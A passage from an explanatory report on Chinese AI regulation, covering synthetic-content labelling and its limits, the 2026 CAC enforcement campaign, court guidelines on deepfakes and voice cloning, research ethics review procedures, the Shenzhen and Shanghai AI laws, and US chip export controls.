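| Metadata showing that AI made the content | It is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but Li declares that AI made it | It may be AI-generated |
| No metadata or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |
| None of these | None required |

The platform then adds its own name or code and an item number to the metadata. The 2022 draft would have stopped the spread of an unlabelled video, but under the 2025 measures the platform adds the missing notice itself.

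Both kinds of label are easy to lose. Li can crop a label out of the corner of the picture, or cut the first two seconds from the video. If she records her screen while the video plays, the new file will not contain the original metadata. The research programme AlgoSoc points out that ordinary editing software may also alter or remove metadata. A watermark hidden in the picture could survive some of these changes, but the standard makes watermarks optional. In 2025, an anonymous lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs doubted that platforms and regulators had reliable tools for identifying synthetic content.

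The measures forbid people from maliciously removing labels or offering services that help others do so, which gives officials grounds to punish someone they catch. But a fraudster can use a tool that never added a label, or clone a voice for a phone call that no platform checks. Users can also lawfully ask a provider for a copy without a visible label. The provider must first make the user's labelling duties clear in the service agreement, and must keep a record for at least six months.

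A video without a label may therefore still be synthetic. A label shows how the content was made, but not whether its message is true. Labels are probably most useful when people share a convincing clip without meaning to deceive anyone. They also help a platform find other copies of a file whose metadata is intact.

### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, the deliberate corruption of AI data, and missing or poor labels. By early July, officials and platforms had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and had removed over 6 million items and nine open-source data sets, according to the CAC notice in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

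The second phase dealt with false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content, harm to minors and fake accounts run by AI. In September, Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gave totals of 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps.

The totals show that enforcement was extensive, but they don't measure how many people or companies follow the rules. Nobody knows how much illegal material there was. Removing 5.61 million items would have cleared 94 percent of it if platforms had hosted 6 million such items, but less than 1 percent if they had hosted 600 million. The count also rises when platforms search harder or define a violation more broadly, even if users' behaviour stays the same.

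Neither notice shows how many items lacked a label, how many were fraudulent, or how often platforms removed something by mistake. A better test, which the CAC's figures don't include, would be to post AI-generated videos, some of them cropped or re-recorded, and count how many the platforms label.

### Suing over a cloned face or voice

Under the 2022 draft, anyone who harmed others by breaking the rules would have borne civil liability. The final text omits this provision, so people seeking compensation have had to rely on the civil code and other general laws. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided the country's first case on AI voice cloning, brought by a plaintiff named Yin. According to a summary by WIPO (2025), the UN agency for intellectual property, Yin had made a recording for one company, which passed it on, and sued five companies. The court held that recreating an identifiable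 voice without consent can infringe a person's rights.

The Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for such disputes on 7 September 2026. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that making or spreading a recognisable digital copy of someone without consent infringes that person's rights. A provider can be liable if it learns that its system is producing infringing content and fails to act in time. Users who deliberately prompt a system to produce such content can also be liable. A victim can ask for an injunction, for example against a fake sexual video, if waiting would cause serious and irreversible harm.

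Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* adds that relatives of someone who has died can claim damages when an unauthorised likeness harms that person's name, image or reputation. Consumers deceived by a fake celebrity endorsement can seek punitive damages.

The guidelines are a policy document and create no new law. *The Evolving Relationship* (2026), from the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, explains that formal judicial interpretations are meant to last and take longer to write. The drafters consulted lower courts, government bodies, industry and scholars, but not the general public.

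Chen could now cite the guidelines against Li if she made her video without his consent. Suing the companies would be harder. The lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the person suing must generally prove fault. Judges are to consider factors such as whether a company could foresee and control the risk and what it did to prevent harm. The app company would be in a weak position if it had ignored a complaint from Chen, but the model firm might never have known about the video. The court chose this standard to avoid discouraging a young industry, but some victims will fail to prove their case as a result.

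### Protection against fraud, and its cost to speech

The same duties serve to curb both abuse and political speech. Identity checks help police find someone who clones a voice to steal money, but they also expose the author of a political joke. When an app screens uploads, it can block a fake sexual video or a satire of an official. During the 2026 campaign, platforms enlarged their databases of faces and voices to detect impersonation, so they now hold more sensitive data about people.

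Labels and consent rules can protect people from deception and from misuse of their face and voice without controlling opinion. Article 4 goes further by requiring services to follow the "correct political direction", and the content bans in Article 6 apply even to videos clearly labelled as synthetic. A platform may remove a labelled parody that deceives nobody, because an official could decide that it harms the nation's image. The ban on harming the nation's image is so vague that a cautious company has good reason to block more than the law forbids.

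The CAC's list of cases from the second phase shows that this control extends beyond plainly harmful content such as cloned public figures and fake disaster scenes. The first case concerns accounts that used AI to rewrite the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* with altered characters and lurid plots. The CAC accuses these accounts of producing "digital slop" to attract viewers, but does not allege fraud or impersonation.

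## Research ethics guidance, the Shenzhen and Shanghai AI laws, and US chip controls

The national rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis apply mainly to services that the public uses. The Ethics Opinions of March 2022 apply to research, which may take place years before anyone sells a product. They cover all of science and technology and name artificial intelligence, life science and medicine as key areas for ethical standards and new legislation.

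### What the Ethics Opinions require

The General Offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued the document jointly. Its English version, the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), contains five principles for research:

- advance human wellbeing
- respect the right to life, including people's safety, dignity, privacy and right to choose whether to take part
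- treat social groups fairly and prevent discrimination
- assess risks and keep them under reasonable control
- be open about the research and let the public take part where reasonable

These principles do not settle hard cases. For example, a hospital that trains software on patient records may improve wellbeing but intrude on privacy, and the Opinions do not rank one above the other. The more practical parts of the Opinions cover who reviews what.

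Universities, laboratories, hospitals and companies must review their own research. A committee has to approve any work that involves people or laboratory animals, and an organisation that cannot set one up must use another's. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the secretariat of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, which coordinates the system. Other ministries and local governments supervise research in their own fields and regions.

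In *New Guideline Will Enhance Oversight of Research in Frontier Fields* (2022), a China Daily article reposted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, vice-minister Xiangli Bin said that oversight had not kept up with the growth of Chinese science. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI ethics centre at the academy, welcomed the rule that international projects must also pass review in the partners' home countries. He said foreign researchers could no longer come to China for studies that their own countries considered too risky.

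A weakness of self-review is that a committee may have to stop a project its employer wants. The Opinions tell employers to let committees work independently and call for outside experts to check reviews of high-risk research.

### Changes from the 2021 draft

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology had published a draft, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), in July 2021. The final text is stricter about review. The draft required a committee's approval for research on people or animals only if the ethical risks were high. It also proposed only to study a list of high-risk activities, whereas the final text requires the national commission to draw one up and researchers to register such work. The final text also adds a clause calling for ethics governance to follow laws and regulations.

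The draft would have allowed officials to ban a person permanently from a field of research, however the work was funded. The final text allows only a temporary ban, and only from government-funded research. It also drops an explicit right for participants to withdraw from a study, leaving a shorter reference to their "right to know" and "right to choose".

### Sanctions without fines

Under the Opinions, an employer, funder or ministry can stop a project, recover its funding, revoke awards, cancel professional certificates and impose the temporary ban. The Opinions set no fines, and officials must apply these sanctions "in accordance with law". Because a policy document cannot create legal penalties, the Opinions instruct departments to write rules on punishing violations and to get ethics requirements into legislation.

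This leaves a gap for private companies, because losing access to government grants matters little to a company that pays for its own research, though it could end a university researcher's career.

### From principles to a review procedure

Trial measures that took effect on 1 December 2023 set a procedure for the existing duty of self-review. According to AGORA's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), a committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a full review meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision.

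Seven kinds of research also need approval from a panel of outside experts, which a ministry or provincial government appoints. Three of the seven concern AI:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer public attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

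The English translations leave some doubt about which AI developers need a committee. The Opinions require one for every organisation working on AI, while the 2023 measures require one only for those whose research touches on sensitive ethical areas.

Ten government departments adopted AI-specific rules on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services* (2026), exactly four years after the Opinions appeared. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the rules in full.

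Suppose that a company wants to develop software that sets insulin doses without asking a doctor. The review would go through these steps:

1. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application covers the data, the algorithm, the expected users, the risks and an emergency plan.
2. The committee considers human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Here it would have to ask whether a patient can override a dose, and whether the records would show what caused a wrong one.
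3. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse. The applicant can appeal within three working days.
4. If the committee approves, the project goes to an outside expert panel, because the software is highly autonomous and could endanger health. The panel has another 30 days.
5. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion. It then normally checks the project at least every six months, and can suspend or end it.

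A project with no more than everyday risks can go through a simplified review by two committee members.

Article 26 of the 2026 measures limits the role of the outside panels. An AI project may skip the panel if it already has to go through a procedure, such as algorithm filing, that takes ethics into account. Many public chatbots could qualify, so the CAC probably remains the main outside check on them. Their developers would still need the first review. Commentary by Geopolitechs describes proof of ethics review as part of algorithm filing, but the translated measures contain no such requirement.

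The 2026 measures again set no penalties of their own. They refer officials to laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so a company's punishment depends on which law it has also broken. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) links the measures to an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that called for more concrete work on AI ethics.

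In May the industry ministry launched a trial programme for AI ethics review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports that guidelines followed in August for the development, testing and clinical use of AI medical imaging systems.

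On 30 November the science ministry issued guidelines for robots. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots must carry a visible marker and must not imitate people in ways that could cause confusion. People must be able to pause or stop the robots. Developers of robots for children, the elderly and people with disabilities should prevent emotional manipulation and over-reliance.

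The 2022 Opinions also called for a national society for science and technology ethics. It was not founded until 27 November 2026, at Fudan University in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

It is hard to tell whether self-review stops bad projects. Committees must register on a national platform and report every year, but neither the 2023 nor the 2026 measures require anyone to publish how many projects the committees refuse. Even that number would be hard to interpret. A committee might refuse few projects because it is lax or because researchers avoid proposing risky ones.

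### Shenzhen: trials for products without a standard

Shenzhen and Shanghai wrote their AI laws mainly to help the industry grow. Shenzhen passed China's first such law on 30 August 2022. The city had over 1,300 AI-related companies, the second-highest number in the country, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022). Only ten of the Shenzhen law's 73 articles are in the chapter on governance. Most of the others provide for funding, land, data, computing power and help with recruiting.

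The English text of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) defines AI as the "simulation, extension, or expansion of human intelligence" by computers or the equipment they control. Such systems sense their surroundings, acquire knowledge and draw conclusions. City officials wanted a definition partly because cities counted AI companies in different ways.

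Article 44 allows trials of low-risk AI products that do not yet have a national or local standard but meet advanced international ones, except in areas involving national security, the public interest or personal safety. Factory software that finds scratches on phone screens would probably qualify, but a delivery robot on a crowded pavement probably would not, because it could injure someone.

The article does not name an office to apply to, limit the length of a trial or define "low-risk". Article 66 leaves the risk levels to later city measures. It requires an assessment beforehand and risk warnings for high-risk uses, and advance disclosure of information and later follow-up by officials for other uses.

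The law also creates an AI ethics committee to draft standards, supervise how companies follow them and study effects on employment. The city's industry bureau does the committee's daily work. The bureau is also responsible for developing the AI industry, so it has a conflict of interest when a promising local company breaks the rules.

Article 72 of Shenzhen's AI law forbids AI developers and providers from discriminating against users by race, gender, nationality, ethnicity or religion. The CAC had dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags from its Recommendation Provisions, so Shenzhen's law is stronger than the national rule on this point. Penalties for violating Article 72 have to come from other laws.

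The South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub* reports that lawmakers deleted a proposed fast track for approving tests of medical AI. The newspaper says the final law only encourages hospitals to use AI products, but Article 46 also encourages them to accept each other's ethics reviews of clinical trials and allows inspection reports from approved outside laboratories. These steps could save time without lowering the standard for approval.

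### Shanghai: computing power, data and leniency

Shanghai passed its law on 22 September and put it into force on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's. The first part, in the translation AGORA's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022), sets out support for three things that AI developers need:

- **Computing power:** The city is to build public computing facilities, subsidise their use and make sure that small and medium-sized companies get access.
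- **Data:** Officials are to keep an updated list of public data that companies can use, and to open more data in fields such as health and self-driving cars. Companies can trade data products on the Shanghai Data Exchange.
- **Algorithms:** The city is to support open-source projects and help industry groups compile a catalogue of recommended models. It is also to explore a filing system for models that have passed tests.

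The later articles of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) require officials to keep a list of high-risk products and services and review whether they are necessary, legitimate and controllable. City departments may also list minor violations that they will not punish, and respond to them with criticism, guidance or a meeting with the company. The law does not itself excuse any violation, since a department must first draw up the list, which must comply with national law.

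| | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Assessment beforehand and risk warnings (Art. 66) | Official list and compliance review (Art. 65) |
| Other AI | Disclosure beforehand, tracking afterwards (Art. 66) | Disclosure beforehand, control afterwards (Art. 65) |
| Trials | Low-risk products that meet advanced international standards (Art. 44) | Promoted for medium- and low-risk products (Art. 65) |
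| Minor violations | No specific rule | Departments may list those they will not punish (Art. 65) |
| Ethics committee | Sets standards and supervises companies (Art. 65) | Writes guidelines, assesses risks and advises (Art. 66) |
| Explaining algorithms that affect the public interest | Required (Art. 71) | Encouraged (Art. 16) |

Shanghai's law goes further than Shenzhen's in protecting workers. Article 69 forbids employers from setting discriminatory conditions when they use AI to discipline staff, schedule work, hire or promote.

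Neither law requires officials to publish the trials they allow or the penalties they waive, so it is unclear how often companies have benefited. The newspaper reports from 2022 describe Shenzhen's trial clause but do not name a product that used it. Counting AI companies in the two cities would not help either, because both had large technology industries before the laws.

### The US chip controls

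On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips that reached both of two thresholds:

- **Processing performance:** trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
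- **Interconnect speed:** the chip could exchange 600 gigabytes or more per second with other chips.

Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on many chips at once. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that officials would presumptively deny licences. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, so the company made the A800 for China with a slower connection:

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect speed | Covered in 2022? |
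|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |

In 2023 the department dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 under the export controls. It also added limits based on performance relative to chip size. Export Compliance Daily quotes the department's explanation that chips below the old limits were still useful for training military AI.

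In late 2026 the United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that a senior official pressed staff to speed up approval of Nvidia H200 sales. A 16 November rule targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

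### Did the controls make China's rules more lenient?

The events of 2022 offer little support for the idea that a chip shortage could make Chinese officials more reluctant to burden AI companies with rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed their laws before the new US controls of 7 October, so they cannot have been responding to them. Shanghai's law already supported the design of AI chips and the use of domestic ones in major computing projects. Earlier US restrictions may have played a part, since the South China Morning Post was already describing limited access to advanced chips as an obstacle for China when it reported on Shenzhen's law.

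The Deep Synthesis Provisions are a better test, because the CAC adopted the final text on 3 November, less than four weeks after the controls. That text was less strict than the January draft on several points. But the CAC had also softened parts of the Recommendation Provisions in 2021, before the controls, and it made other parts of both rules stricter. Consultation with companies and other ministries could explain the changes equally well.

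Later policy combined support with more regulation. Geopolitechs describes the 2026 ethics measures as an attempt to manage risk while promoting development, and the measures offer small companies help with reviews. The Ethics Opinions had the same two aims in March 2022, seven months before the US chip controls. Chip shortages may have made officials more cautious about particular rules, but the texts' publication dates are not enough to distinguish that influence from China's existing wish to build its own AI industry.
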